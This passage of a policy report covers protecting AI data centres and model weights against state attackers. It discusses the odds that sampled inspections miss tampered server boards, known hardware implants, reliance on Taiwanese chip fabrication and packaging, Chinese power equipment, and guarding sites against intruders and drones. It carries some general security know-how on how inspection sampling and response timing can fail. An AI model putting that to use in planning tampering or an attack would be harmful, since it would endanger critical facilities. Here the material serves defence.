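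This assumes that inspectors recognise every altered board they examine. If they recognise one only half the time, then with 500 inspections each altered board has a 2.5% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one is only about 40%. They would need about 2,780 inspections to raise that chance to 95%.

| Inspection | Chance of finding at least one altered board |
|---|---|
| 500 boards, perfect recognition | About 64% |
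| 1,390 boards, perfect recognition | About 95% |
| 500 boards, each altered one recognised half the time | About 40% |
| 2,780 boards, each altered one recognised half the time | About 95% |
| All 10,000 boards, each altered one recognised one time in ten | About 88% |

The last row suggests that a weak but cheap electronic test on every board can be more useful than a perfect inspection of a few. But the calculation assumes that each failure to recognise an altered board is independent of the others. If the spies altered all 20 boards in the same way, a test may catch all of them or none. If there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' method can detect that alteration at all, 500 inspections succeed only about 32% of the time, and even inspecting every board succeeds at most 50% of the time. Adding a second, different method would help more than inspecting more boards with the first.

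The sample also has to be drawn at random from the whole delivery. Suppose the boards come in 100 crates and all 20 altered ones are in the same crate. Inspectors who save time by emptying five crates still examine 500 boards, but they have only a 5% chance of opening that crate.

If inspectors find an altered board, the developer should stop installing the boards and check all of them for the same change, because on average a sample of 500 contains one altered board and leaves 19 in the delivery. The most capable attackers may alter only one board and make sure that it reaches the building they are targeting. A random sample of 500 would miss that board 95% of the time, so inspectors have to rely more on custody records and warnings from intelligence agencies against these attackers.

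### Confirmed implants and disputed ones

States have tampered with hardware for decades, and several cases are well established.

| Case | What happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typewriters in the US embassy in Moscow | Soviet spies hid bugs in 16 typewriters, and some worked for years before the NSA found them in 1984 | The NSA has published a history |
| Crypto AG | The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned this Swiss firm and weakened its cipher machines | A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the ownership in 2020 |
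| Intercepted network equipment | NSA staff opened shipments, added implants and sent them on to their targets | An internal NSA document, leaked and published in 2014 |
| Hezbollah's pagers | Israel supplied pagers containing explosives, which killed at least 12 people and injured thousands in September 2024 | Israel's prime minister acknowledged approving the operation |

In these cases spies altered hardware during design, manufacture or delivery. The Moscow case is the most useful for inspectors. Routine sweeps had missed the bugs, and the NSA found them only after shipping tons of embassy equipment home and X-raying it. Inspection can work, but in this case it required a strong suspicion and a national laboratory.

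The evidence for the best-known report of server tampering is much weaker. In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported, mostly from unnamed sources, that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to Supermicro server boards that reached Apple, Amazon and other companies. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro later said an outside firm had tested its boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published more in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board.

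Claims about tampering with power equipment have similar gaps. Harris and Harris write that back-door electronics "are known to have been installed" in Chinese-made transformers, but they cite only a television network's news story. In May 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported that American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. Even if accurate, the finding would not prove sabotage, because a manufacturer might have innocent reasons for not documenting a device.

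There is no confirmed public case of a state planting hardware in an AI developer's servers. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because few people look for implants, and an agency that found one might keep quiet to watch who used it. But there is good evidence that attackers exploit ordinary firmware flaws. A developer working towards SL3 should therefore spend mainly on fixing these flaws, and leave expensive searches for implants to companies that expect attacks from the best intelligence services.

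### What a government can add

An agency that has intercepted shipments knows which seals are easy to copy and which changes inspectors tend to miss. It can turn some of that knowledge into an unclassified checklist and brief cleared staff on the rest. Nevo also wants the government to license or release anti-tamper technology, though he acknowledges that the government has kept some of it secret. Secrecy is a fair concern, because accelerators are sold worldwide and foreign engineers could take them apart to study the protection. An agency could reduce that risk by testing chips for a developer without handing over the technology.

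Nevo would make CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation responsible for test beds where experts try to break into AI hardware. A shared laboratory makes sense because a developer may need the most expensive equipment only a few times a year. The laboratory could also compare boards that rival companies would not normally show each other.

Nevo also suggests that the government publish a list of trusted suppliers. Developers then wouldn't each have to audit the same factories, but foreign spies would learn which factories are worth infiltrating. The agency would have to re-examine listed companies regularly and give them notice and a hearing before removing them.

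Tracking individual components from manufacture to installation would help when somebody finds an altered part. An agency could look up where the rest of the batch went, which no single buyer knows, and warn every data centre that received it, including those of competing companies.

Public research funding suits problems that no supplier will solve alone. IAPS proposes two new posts at DARPA, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains, partly because responsibility for these defences is spread across many vendors. Nevo wants public funding to continue until a prototype works in realistic conditions. Technical standards are also needed for attestation, the method a chip uses to prove its identity and which software it is running. According to the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, these standards must be agreed before a government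 can require attestation.

### Trusted Foundry: guarding the factory

The Pentagon and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2003 to supply the government with chips from factories it had vetted. Chesebrough (2023) lists its benefits as protection against tampering and reverse engineering, a more secure supply, and an assured chain of custody. GAO notes that the first contract went to IBM in 2004.

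The programme gave defence projects access to vetted factories for custom chips, but covered only a small part of the microelectronics they used. A participant in a National Academies workshop pointed out that the rule requiring accredited suppliers applied to custom chips and not to off-the-shelf components. Off-the-shelf components make up a large majority of the microelectronics in Pentagon systems, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD releases findings from independent panel review of Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*.

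The trusted foundry model also fell behind commercial technology. GAO found that the Pentagon has very little influence on the chip market because it buys small numbers of unusual chips. IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries in 2015, and three years later GlobalFoundries stopped developing the most advanced processes. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) quotes a director's view that the approach "had failed".

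The Pentagon's alternative to relying on a vetted factory is quantifiable assurance, which uses evidence about how a chip was made. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* explains that this evidence comes from data and processes that commercial manufacturers already have. A factory that measures its wafers to find defects might use the same measurements to detect an unauthorised change.

In 2023 an independent panel of 27 experts concluded that both Trusted Foundry and quantifiable assurance can reduce risk. They thought Trusted Foundry relied too heavily on trusting people, which Breaking Defense quotes them as saying "leaves it vulnerable to integrity and confidentiality violations". They advised the Pentagon to spend more on quantifiable assurance and less on Trusted Foundry, which covers only the least risky stages of a chip's life, and those only partly, MeriTalk reports. But they also found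 that the Pentagon had no clear goals for quantifiable assurance and had not worked out what data it needed, how long the checks would take or what they would cost. By then the Pentagon had missed a January 2021 deadline for setting standards for trusted supply chains, according to DoD OIG.

Trusted Foundry would suit AI developers badly, because private companies can use it only when working on a government contract, and the accelerators they want come mainly from TSMC's commercial production lines. Quantifiable assurance suits large volumes much better, because checking production data does not require inspecting every chip. Nvidia is also one of TSMC's largest customers, so it can ask for data that the Pentagon could not get. However, the method requires manufacturers to share their most closely guarded production data, and a dishonest manufacturer could falsify it.

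### The Joint Federated Assurance Center: sharing the laboratories

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) connects Pentagon laboratories and experts who look for weaknesses in software and hardware. *Joint Federated Assurance Center Overview* (Nowotny, 2022) traces it to the defence laws for 2013 and 2014. Staff on a weapons programme who are worried about a chip can send JFAC a request, and it finds a laboratory to help.

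The clearest public achievement of the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC) is its guidance. Its NSA laboratory defined three levels of hardware assurance for custom chips, and the right level depends on how much national harm a compromised chip would do (NSA, 2022). According to the NSA, the laboratory then published advice on protecting chips that customers can reprogram, from manufacture until the device is first connected. JFAC's website is free and open to private companies, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Releases New Joint Federated Assurance Center Portal* (2023). By 2022, JFAC also had a charter, funding and designated laboratories.

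These are useful, but they do not show how often JFAC finds tampering. There seems to be no public count of the chips its laboratories have examined or found to be altered. Publishing even rough totals would help officials decide whether AI hardware needs the same attention.

JFAC's laboratories exist to serve defence programmes and could not examine every board that AI developers buy. Developers could use the guidance now, and a law or agreement could let them send the laboratories a few suspicious parts each year. Nevo similarly suggests that JFAC teach AI companies its methods for auditing code.

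### Does safety require controlling the whole supply chain?

Harris and Harris think screening hardware on arrival is not enough against an attacker who controls major parts of the supply chain. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is full control of every component, from mining to final installation. He was applying the standard he considers appropriate for weapons of mass destruction.

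The official is probably right that anything short of full control leaves some risk, but full control would leave some too, because a spy can bribe an engineer in Arizona as well as one in Taiwan. Potomac Institute (2024) similarly writes that making chips in America will not by itself ensure that they are free of malware or spyware. The official's standard would also take years to meet, as Harris and Harris admit, and developers would have to use ordinary hardware in the meantime.

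The SL5 draft instead tries to limit what an altered part can do. Connections between sites would pass through two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a backdoor in one would not expose the data. Accelerators would keep data encrypted until it is inside the chip, so an altered server board or BMC could not read the weights. Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave the area that holds the weights. In another invented example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second, copying them out would take about six months, even if the thief controlled half the servers in the room.

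This approach has limits. Two encryption devices with different brand names may contain the same chip, so the buyer also has to check their parts. Even with the data limit, a training method that fits in a few sentences would get out in under a second. None of these measures would stop an altered power supply from failing on command, although spare equipment and regular backups would reduce the damage. The accelerator still has to be genuine, because it handles the weights unencrypted. Current products are also not ready for this role. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the server's main processor for some of these protections.

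The official's advice therefore makes most sense for a few parts: the accelerators, the devices that encrypt data or limit its flow, and the keys that sign firmware. A government could help developers verify these as thoroughly as it verifies parts for its own most sensitive systems. For most other parts, a developer can accept some risk of tampering if it designs the system so that no single altered part can expose the weights or stop work for long.

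## Reducing dependence on suppliers an adversary controls or could cut off

A hostile government could reduce a data centre's computing capacity without tampering with any parts, by making a supplier it controls stop shipping or by blockading the place where a supplier operates. Inspecting parts doesn't protect against this. Buyers usually know their direct suppliers but not those suppliers' own suppliers, and few buyers order enough to persuade anyone to build a new factory. Governments can help with both problems.

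### From a map to a remedy

A buyer starts by listing every part the site cannot run without. It asks each supplier where its components come from, then asks the makers of those components the same question. For example, an American company may assemble a large transformer, which converts the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. But Cleveland-Cliffs is the only company that makes the special steel for the transformer's core in the United States, and the electronics that monitor its temperature may be Chinese. Suppliers often refuse to share such details with customers. Nevo proposes that the Bureau of Industry and Security map these supply chains, and its legal power to compel companies to answer industrial surveys is a good reason to give it the job. He also wants it to list alternatives to each part, with their cost and performance.

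The next step is to find parts that only one company or region can supply. Two brands count as one source if both depend on the same company for a component, as many server makers do with ASPEED's management chips. The buyer should also note what an enemy could do with each part. A transformer's foreign-made steel core can't receive commands, so the only risk is that the supply is cut off. A Chinese controller with a network connection is also a security risk, but replacing that one component may solve the problem.

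The buyer then estimates how long it would take to find another supplier, wait for it to expand production, and test and install the substitute. If this takes 24 months and the stock on hand lasts three, the site is exposed for 21 months. The right remedy depends heavily on the length of this gap, because subsidising a factory that opens in four years won't help a site that could run out of parts within months.

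### Fabrication in Taiwan

TSMC makes nearly all the leading AI processors, mostly in Taiwan, which China claims. The main attempt to spread the risk is TSMC's site in Arizona, where the company planned in 2020 to spend $12 billion. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026) puts the plan at $265 billion, for 10 chip factories (fabs), two packaging plants and a research centre.

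| Arizona fab | Process (smaller is newer) | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nanometres | TSMC is installing equipment and aims to start production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2-nanometre family | Under construction; equipment due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2-nanometre family | Under construction |
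| Fifth phase | Not yet clear | Groundbreaking on 4 December |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment date for the third fab. The production date for the second is a target, according to EconoTimes' *TSMC Schedules Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase; Second Fab Targets 2027 3-Nanometer Output* (2026). Many of the newest accelerators need a 3-nanometre process, so Arizona cannot make their processors until the second fab opens. TSMC also introduces new processes in Taiwan first. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026) lists a fab in Hsinchu that was already increasing 2-nanometre production in June.

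In April 2025 Harris and Harris estimated that the first Arizona fab could probably make the equivalent of 11.5 million Nvidia H100 accelerators a year. They started from 20,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month, with 60 chips per wafer, and assumed that 80% of the chips would work. Their figure is an upper limit because it assumes the fab would make nothing else, although at the time it was mostly making iPhone chips. It also counts bare processors, which can't be used until they are packaged with memory.

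An American fab still depends on foreign suppliers. It prints circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, which are so complex that ASML has to keep a full-time team on site to maintain them. Much of the memory in accelerators comes from South Korea.

A blockade of Taiwan would stop deliveries of new and replacement accelerators to American data centres, but those already installed would keep running, so the harm would grow over months and years. Harris and Harris accept that domestic chip production matters less if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives within about two years, because the United States probably already has enough chips to train it.

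### Packaging: more capacity, mostly in the same place

CoWoS is TSMC's main method for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. Harris and Harris considered packaging a tighter bottleneck than fabrication and put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at 15,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. That was probably too low even then. *CoWoS Capacity Set to Skyrocket by 2026*, a post by Nenni on a chip industry forum, gives 13,000 to 16,000 for 2023 and 35,000 to 40,000 for 2024, so Harris and Harris may have used an old forecast.

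The figure is now far out of date. In June 2026 TrendForce, a market research firm, reported an estimate that TSMC could reach 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month this year, and that outside contractors could add 50,000 to 60,000. TrendForce expects the severe shortage to start easing by 2027.

| | Harris and Harris, April 2025 | 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC's packaging capacity | 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 | 120,000 to 140,000 during 2026 |
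| TSMC's later capacity | 150,000 a month by 2028 | Growth of more than 60% planned by 2027 |
| Amkor's plant in Arizona | Complete in 2028 | Production due in early 2028 |
| Amkor's share | About 10% of TSMC's 2028 capacity | About 7% of the whole industry's 2026 capacity, if its planned 14,500 wafers a month has not changed |

Harris and Harris converted a number of wafers into a number of accelerators, but repeating their calculation with the new figures would be misleading. They assumed 60 accelerators per packaging wafer, which is roughly how many bare H100 processors fit on a wafer. Fewer packaged units fit because each also needs room for memory, and newer accelerators are larger still.

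The new figures make a shortage less worrying, but supply still depends heavily on Taiwan. In 2025 almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity was there. The company aims to open its first packaging plant abroad, in Arizona, by 2029, according to *台積電首揭亞利桑那州先進封裝廠2029啟用 為海外首座先進封裝廠*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Until then, TSMC has to send processors from Arizona to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, so a blockade could stop production even of accelerators whose processors are made in the US.

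Amkor, an American packaging company, may help a little sooner. Chen (2026) reports in *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona* that Amkor and TSMC have agreed to expand packaging together in Arizona. But according to the Taiwanese report, Amkor is expected to handle the method Apple uses and only the later stages of CoWoS, so AI accelerators may still depend on Taiwan after Amkor's facility opens in 2028. Intel also has comparable capacity, at least 5,000 wafers a month by Harris and Harris's count, much of it in North America. A chip designer would need time to adapt an accelerator to Intel's method, and should ideally do so before a crisis.

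### Power and cooling equipment

American data centres use Chinese parts throughout their electrical supply. Harris and Harris write that the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain them, though they don't give a count. They also list generators, backup power supplies and copper cables. Less is public about cooling. The Yeshiva World's *Administration Weighs Ban on Chinese Data Center Equipment in Critical U.S. Infrastructure*, a summary of Reuters reporting from August, names cooling fans and power meters among the products officials were examining.

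Transformers take a long time to replace, wherever they come from. Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, put the average wait for a large power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. The wait may have changed since, so a security chief should ask several manufacturers for current quotes.

Harris and Harris expect China to favour its own AI projects and quietly let deliveries to American ones run late. Buyers might blame the delays on high demand. A government could check by comparing how long American buyers wait for Chinese parts with how long they wait for similar parts from elsewhere, and with how long European buyers wait for Chinese parts. If only Chinese deliveries to Americans are slowing down, high demand is unlikely to be the cause.

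For a transformer, it is often best to combine several measures. The operator can buy monitoring electronics from a trusted supplier, order the transformer itself from an ally such as South Korea, and keep a spare.

### Six remedies

| Remedy | How soon it helps | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | As soon as the parts arrive | Purchase, storage and ageing | Buying for the reserve lengthens the queue for everybody else |
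| Allied suppliers | Months if they have spare capacity, years if they have to build | Often somewhat higher prices | A war over Taiwan could also disrupt Japan and South Korea |
| Purchase guarantee | Usually years, while the supplier expands | Little if demand stays high, a lot if it collapses | The state may have to buy parts that nobody wants |
| Subsidy for a domestic plant | About four years for TSMC's first Arizona fab | Billions of dollars for a leading-edge fab | Taxpayers may fund a plant the company would have built anyway |
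| Import restriction | At once against new suspect parts | Falls mostly on buyers | Delays, higher prices and retaliation |
| Tariff | At once as a charge, years later as new supply | Falls mostly on buyers | Can hit allied suppliers as hard as Chinese ones |

Import restrictions and tariffs make foreign parts unavailable or expensive, but someone still has to build replacements. A government that uses these measures should also act to increase supply, preferably beforehand.

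With a purchase guarantee, the government promises to buy a set quantity if no other customer does. This suits packaging and transformers, where manufacturers have plenty of orders today but fear adding capacity for a boom that ends. Harris and Harris suggest guarantees for Intel and Amkor. If the boom lasts, the promise may cost almost nothing.

Nevo's comparison of a parts reserve with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve fits transformers better than accelerators. Oil stays useful, and a well-kept transformer can last for decades. Accelerators fall behind newer models within a few years, so a government that stockpiled them would have to keep replacing expensive chips it had never used.

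### Are two spare transformers worth the money?

All the figures in this example are invented. A data centre needs 10 transformers, each carrying a tenth of the load. The wait for a new one is two years. The site's computing is worth $2 billion a year, so each transformer supports $200 million of it. A transformer costs $6 million, and keeping a spare costs 15% of that each year in finance, storage, testing and ageing. Two spares cost $1.8 million a year.

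If a transformer fails and there is no spare, the site loses $400 million of computing over two years. With a spare that takes a month to install, it loses about $17 million. The spare saves about $383 million, so the pair is worth keeping even if it prevents only one such outage in about 210 years. If the operator could move nine-tenths of the lost work to other sites, the pair would need to prevent one outage in about 21 years to pay for itself.

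The first spare is worth more than the second. If each of the 10 transformers has a 1% chance of failing in any year, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will fail that year, and the first spare saves about $37 million a year on average. The second spare helps only if another transformer fails while the site is still waiting to replace the first spare. It saves about $3.5 million a year, still well above its $900,000 cost.

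Sharing spares saves even more. If 10 such sites shared five spares, the pool would have about a 2% chance of running short over two years. If each site kept its own spare instead, the chance that at least one site ran short would be about 16%, even with twice as many spares in total. A government or an industry group could run the pool, but only if the sites agree on a common design, because utilities and data centres often order transformers to their own specifications.

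These calculations treat failures as independent accidents, but a saboteur might destroy four transformers at once, and then two spares would restore only half the lost power. The operator should store spares away from the originals and preferably buy them from a different manufacturer so that they don't share a hidden fault.

### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to encourage chip manufacturing in the United States and created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in a chip plant. In 2025, Congress raised the credit to 35% for plants whose construction starts by the end of 2026.

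In November 2024, the Biden administration finalised TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, which supported the three fabs TSMC then planned. TSMC now plans to spend $265 billion. The grants equal about 2.5% of that, so they cannot explain most of the expansion. Strong demand, the tax credit and the threat of tariffs probably contributed too, and nobody can say how much TSMC would have built without the grants.

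The Trump administration has kept the programme but changed some of its terms. In August 2025 it used Intel's remaining grants to fund part of a government stake of about 10% in the company. This gives taxpayers a share of any profit, but companies considering future awards may worry that officials will change those terms too.

The CHIPS Act's main result for AI data centres so far is an American source of 4-nanometre processors. In October 2025 Nvidia displayed its first Blackwell wafer made in Arizona. The Act has done much less about chip packaging, and it doesn't cover electrical transformers.

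Tariffs also give TSMC a reason to package chips in Arizona. According to the Taiwanese report on TSMC's plans, processors sent from Arizona to Taiwan for packaging face a tariff of at least 15% on their return. But the packaging plant in Arizona won't be ready for years, and until then the tariff only makes accelerators without an exemption more expensive.

### Commerce's rules on foreign technology

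The Commerce Department can also block suspect equipment under its rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS), which go back to a 2019 executive order. Mondaq's *Commerce Finalizes ICTS Supply Chain Rule* explains that the rules cover technology from companies that a "foreign adversary" such as China or Russia owns, controls or can direct. Commerce can review the purchase, installation or use of such technology, including repairs and software updates, and then prohibit the deal or set conditions. Perkins Coie's *Department Of Commerce Adopts Final Rule* (2025) describes the current version, which dates from December 2024.

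These powers suit data centres well, because Commerce could allow a Chinese transformer if the buyer replaced its electronics. IAPS wants an ICTS rule to discourage Chinese components in AI data centres. But Commerce has made little use of the powers for data centres. By February 2026 the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese data-centre equipment, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Trump pauses China tech bans ahead of Xi summit*. After a trade truce with China in October 2025, leaders told the ICTS office's staff to concentrate on Iran and Russia. In January 2026 Commerce removed the office's head.

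The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, has since taken the lead. It keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it will not authorise and that companies generally cannot import or sell. On 28 July it added foreign-made power inverters with remote connections. An inverter turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. Three weeks later, according to Mondaq's *FCC Issues Updates To Covered List Entry On Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the FCC extended the entry to wired connections and exempted inverters that qualify for an American manufacturing tax credit. The ban covers allied countries' inverters too, unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security approves them. It will affect data centres with their own solar panels or grid-connected batteries, but it does not cover transformers.

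In August the FCC was also drafting a ban on new models of Chinese optical transceivers, which send data through fibre-optic cables inside data centres. Officials hoped to publish it by the end of 2026 but could still change or drop it, according to The Indian Express' *Trump administration drafts curbs on new Chinese data center components*. One Chinese company, Innolight, has 27% of the world market for these devices in data centres. Its competitors would together have to raise production by 37% to replace its output. Its American rivals, Coherent and Lumentum, are too small to replace Chinese suppliers, according to a think tank report cited in the article.

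Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's activity raises serious questions about the future of Commerce's office. But the two agencies have different powers. The FCC can act quickly against connected electronics, but its authorisation system gives it little control over a plain transformer or equipment already in use. Commerce's powers cover more kinds of deal and allow more tailored conditions.

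IAPS also suggests using export licences to influence data centres abroad, for example by requiring foreign operators that want American accelerators to promise not to use certain Chinese parts. The Commerce Department gained more scope to do this in November, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended licence requirements for advanced chips to five more countries, including Malaysia and Brazil. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so the condition would not apply to every data centre there.

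### When a ban does more harm than good

A ban on Chinese parts can delay the data centres it is meant to protect. The planned transceiver ban could raise costs for American cloud companies by forcing them to change suppliers, according to The Indian Express. If the new suppliers cannot expand fast enough, construction may have to wait. In the invented example, a ban that delayed the whole site by three months would cost $500 million in lost computing, which is more than a two-year wait for one transformer would cost.

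China can also retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts, and as part of the truce it agreed to delay export restrictions on them. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade official, told Reuters that this leverage "ties the president's hands". Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, replied in effect that waiting makes things worse, because China gains new leverage through data centres while the United States tries to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. They can both be right, and a government that expects retaliation should stockpile rare earths and develop other sources before it announces a ban.

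Waiting to restrict a supplier is also risky when its equipment is hard to remove. American telecoms networks had installed so much equipment from the Chinese company Huawei that removing it was slow, expensive and incomplete. Banning only new models, as the FCC planned for transceivers, is a sensible compromise because it limits future dependence without removing equipment from working data centres. Officials can set the ban's start date according to how long replacements will take, and exempt products that have no other supplier yet.

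American power equipment can be insecure, just as American chips can. The FCC's exemption for inverters relies on a tax credit that rewards American production, and a company can qualify without anyone testing whether its inverters are secure. Operators should therefore test the controllers in American inverters as thoroughly as those in Chinese ones.

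## Guarding data centres and accelerators

Trusted parts and spare transformers do little good if an attacker can drive a truck through a data centre's gate. Operators can pay for their own fences, alarms and guards, but they need the state's help against attackers whom private guards are not allowed to fight or could not defeat. The accelerators also need their own protection, because thieves can carry them away.

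### Detection, delay and response

Planners start by describing the attackers the site must withstand. This description, called the design basis threat, specifies their numbers, tools and skills, for example eight people with military training, explosives, a truck and an accomplice on the staff. Planners need it to judge whether protections such as walls are strong enough. RAND's attacker classes are a useful start, but they describe the budget and size of a whole operation, not how many people would attack the site or what they would bring.

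Beyond that, guarding a site depends mostly on timing. Sensors detect the attackers, barriers slow them down, and responders have to arrive before the attackers reach their target. A barrier that the attackers cross before the first alarm gives responders no extra time, because they are not yet on their way.

In an invented example, attackers set off a sensor at the fence. They need 1 minute to cross the yard, 3 to get through the outer wall and 4 to break into the server hall, so the barriers hold for 8 minutes after the alarm. The police need 15 minutes to arrive, so the attackers have 7 minutes alone with the servers, and the site's protection has failed. If the fence sensor is broken and the first alarm comes from the door of the server hall, the attackers have 11 minutes alone with them.

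The minutes before police arrive matter more for sabotage than for hardware theft. A saboteur has succeeded once the equipment is broken, while a thief still has to load the accelerators and drive away, and the police may catch him on the road.

| Remedy | Result in the example | Main cost | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more minutes of barriers | Police arrive 3 minutes before the attackers get in | Construction, and slower daily work | Police who are late or outnumbered |
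| Armed guards on site | Guards reach the server hall in 4 minutes, while the attackers are still outside it | About 50 salaries for ten guards on duty at all times | A guard who helps the attackers |
| A spare site | The attackers get in, but the work continues elsewhere | A second set of accelerators, or other work that has to stop | Theft |

Even with the ten extra minutes, the site's protection fails a quarter of the time if the police take 20 minutes on one call in four. Placing sensors further out to detect attackers earlier is often cheaper than building thicker walls, but staff will learn to ignore a sensor that reacts to every deer.

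Keeping ten guards on duty at all times takes about 50 employees, because a week has 168 hours and guards need time for holidays and training. At $150,000 each, they cost $7.5 million a year, which is small next to the value of a large AI site. The guards must be able to hold off attackers until the police arrive, and they need the same screening as technicians.

A spare site is the only one of these remedies that also helps after a fire or missile strike. But it needs an up-to-date copy of the model, which gives thieves a second place to steal it from.

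This timing does not apply to an attacker who stays outside the fence. Transformers, generators and cooling units often stand outdoors, where an attacker may be able to damage them without entering the site. The operator then has to rely on walls, distance and spare equipment.

### What nuclear plants do, and where the comparison fails

American nuclear plants have for decades used a design basis threat, which describes the attack their guards must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's public version includes well-trained attackers willing to die, armed with automatic weapons, explosives and vehicle bombs and helped by an insider, but the commission keeps the exact numbers secret. Each operator pays for its own armed guards, and federal law can exempt them from state limits on their weapons.

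Two exclusions make this a poor model to copy whole for AI data centres. Operators do not have to design their plants to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States. In 2007, when the commission revised the threat that plants must defend against, it left attacks by aircraft to other agencies. Hostile states are the main worry for an AI data centre, and drones are among their likelier weapons.

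A reactor sits inside thick concrete, while much of a data centre's essential equipment stands outdoors. Data centre guards would also find it harder to justify shooting attackers. An attack on a reactor could endanger thousands of people, whereas an attack on a data centre would mostly destroy property, and American law generally does not allow deadly force just to protect property.

A nuclear plant also cannot open without a licence, so a regulator can insist on all this. Nobody sets a design basis threat for commercial data centres. Harris and Harris found that operators' security requirements usually come from contracts with their customers, so they vary by customer. IAPS found no security standard written for AI data centres.

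The division of labour does carry over to data centres. The operator must handle a defined attacker alone, and the state takes responsibility for anything bigger. A government could apply this to the few sites that train or store the most capable models, since guarding every data centre this way would cost far too much. Britain has another version, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, an armed police force that nuclear operators pay for. A 2023 law allows it to work at other sites if ministers agree that national security requires it. Police officers have clearer powers than private guards, so the British arrangement is probably the better one to copy.

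### Powers that companies lack

| Task | What an American company can usually do | What takes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping armed attackers | Hire armed guards, who may defend themselves and others | Pursue and arrest attackers, retake a building, call in soldiers |
| Stopping drones | Watch for them, and put walls or screens around equipment | Jam them, take control of them or shoot them down |
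| Restricting airspace | Ask for a restriction | Impose one and punish people who break it |
| Learning of planned attacks | Report suspicious behaviour | Tap phones, run informants and search homes |

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may be committing a federal crime. Private jamming is also illegal. Certain federal agencies can legally shoot down or jam drones, and since December 2025 the law has also allowed trained state and local police to act. But a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers three kilometres in two and a half minutes, so police who are 15 minutes away would arrive too late. A government that wants to protect a site against drones therefore has to station people and equipment there.

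A government could let private guards, rather than police, jam or shoot down drones. That would be cheaper, but a jammer may disrupt other people's signals, and a drone that guards shoot down can land on a passer-by. Trained police at a handful of sites seem the safer choice.

A ban on flying over a site helps defenders because they can treat any drone inside the zone as suspicious, though it will not stop an attacker. In 2016 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to create a process for owners of critical sites to request limits on drones, but the agency had still not finished the rule by mid-2025.

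Drone attacks inside the United States remain mostly a fear. A Homeland Security spokesperson said in September that the country had not had a large-scale terrorist attack involving drones. The FBI's deputy director told ABC News that he would be "silly" not to expect one at some point, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary*.

Intelligence on planned attacks may be the most valuable help governments can offer, because police who know the date can be there in advance, but intelligence gathering is easy to abuse. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* describes leaked documents in which an intelligence-sharing centre in Pennsylvania warned that state-sponsored groups, criminals and extremists might target data centres. Spencer Reynolds, a lawyer at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, objected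 that agencies have a long history of treating protest or strong opinions as signs of coming violence. The article also reports that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre near their homes, so opposition is almost useless for identifying dangerous people. Police who investigate people for speaking at planning meetings will also lose tips from the neighbours best placed to notice a real plot.

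Finally, a state can threaten to retaliate. Harris and Harris accept that no site can be impenetrable, and want defences good enough to show who was behind an attack, so that the threat is credible. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states as their top priority. Deterrence works less well against lone attackers, who may not expect to escape.

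### Attacks in 2025 and 2026

There seems to have been no publicly confirmed attack on a large data centre in 2025. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, called this the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider.

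| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | Drones damage three AWS facilities in the Gulf | Confirmed by AWS |
| April 2026 | A man attacks the home of OpenAI's chief executive with a firebomb, then threatens to burn down its headquarters | Alleged; not a data centre |
| 21 June 2026 | A man tries to blow up part of a substation serving data centres in Mesa, Arizona | Alleged; trial due on 10 March 2027 |
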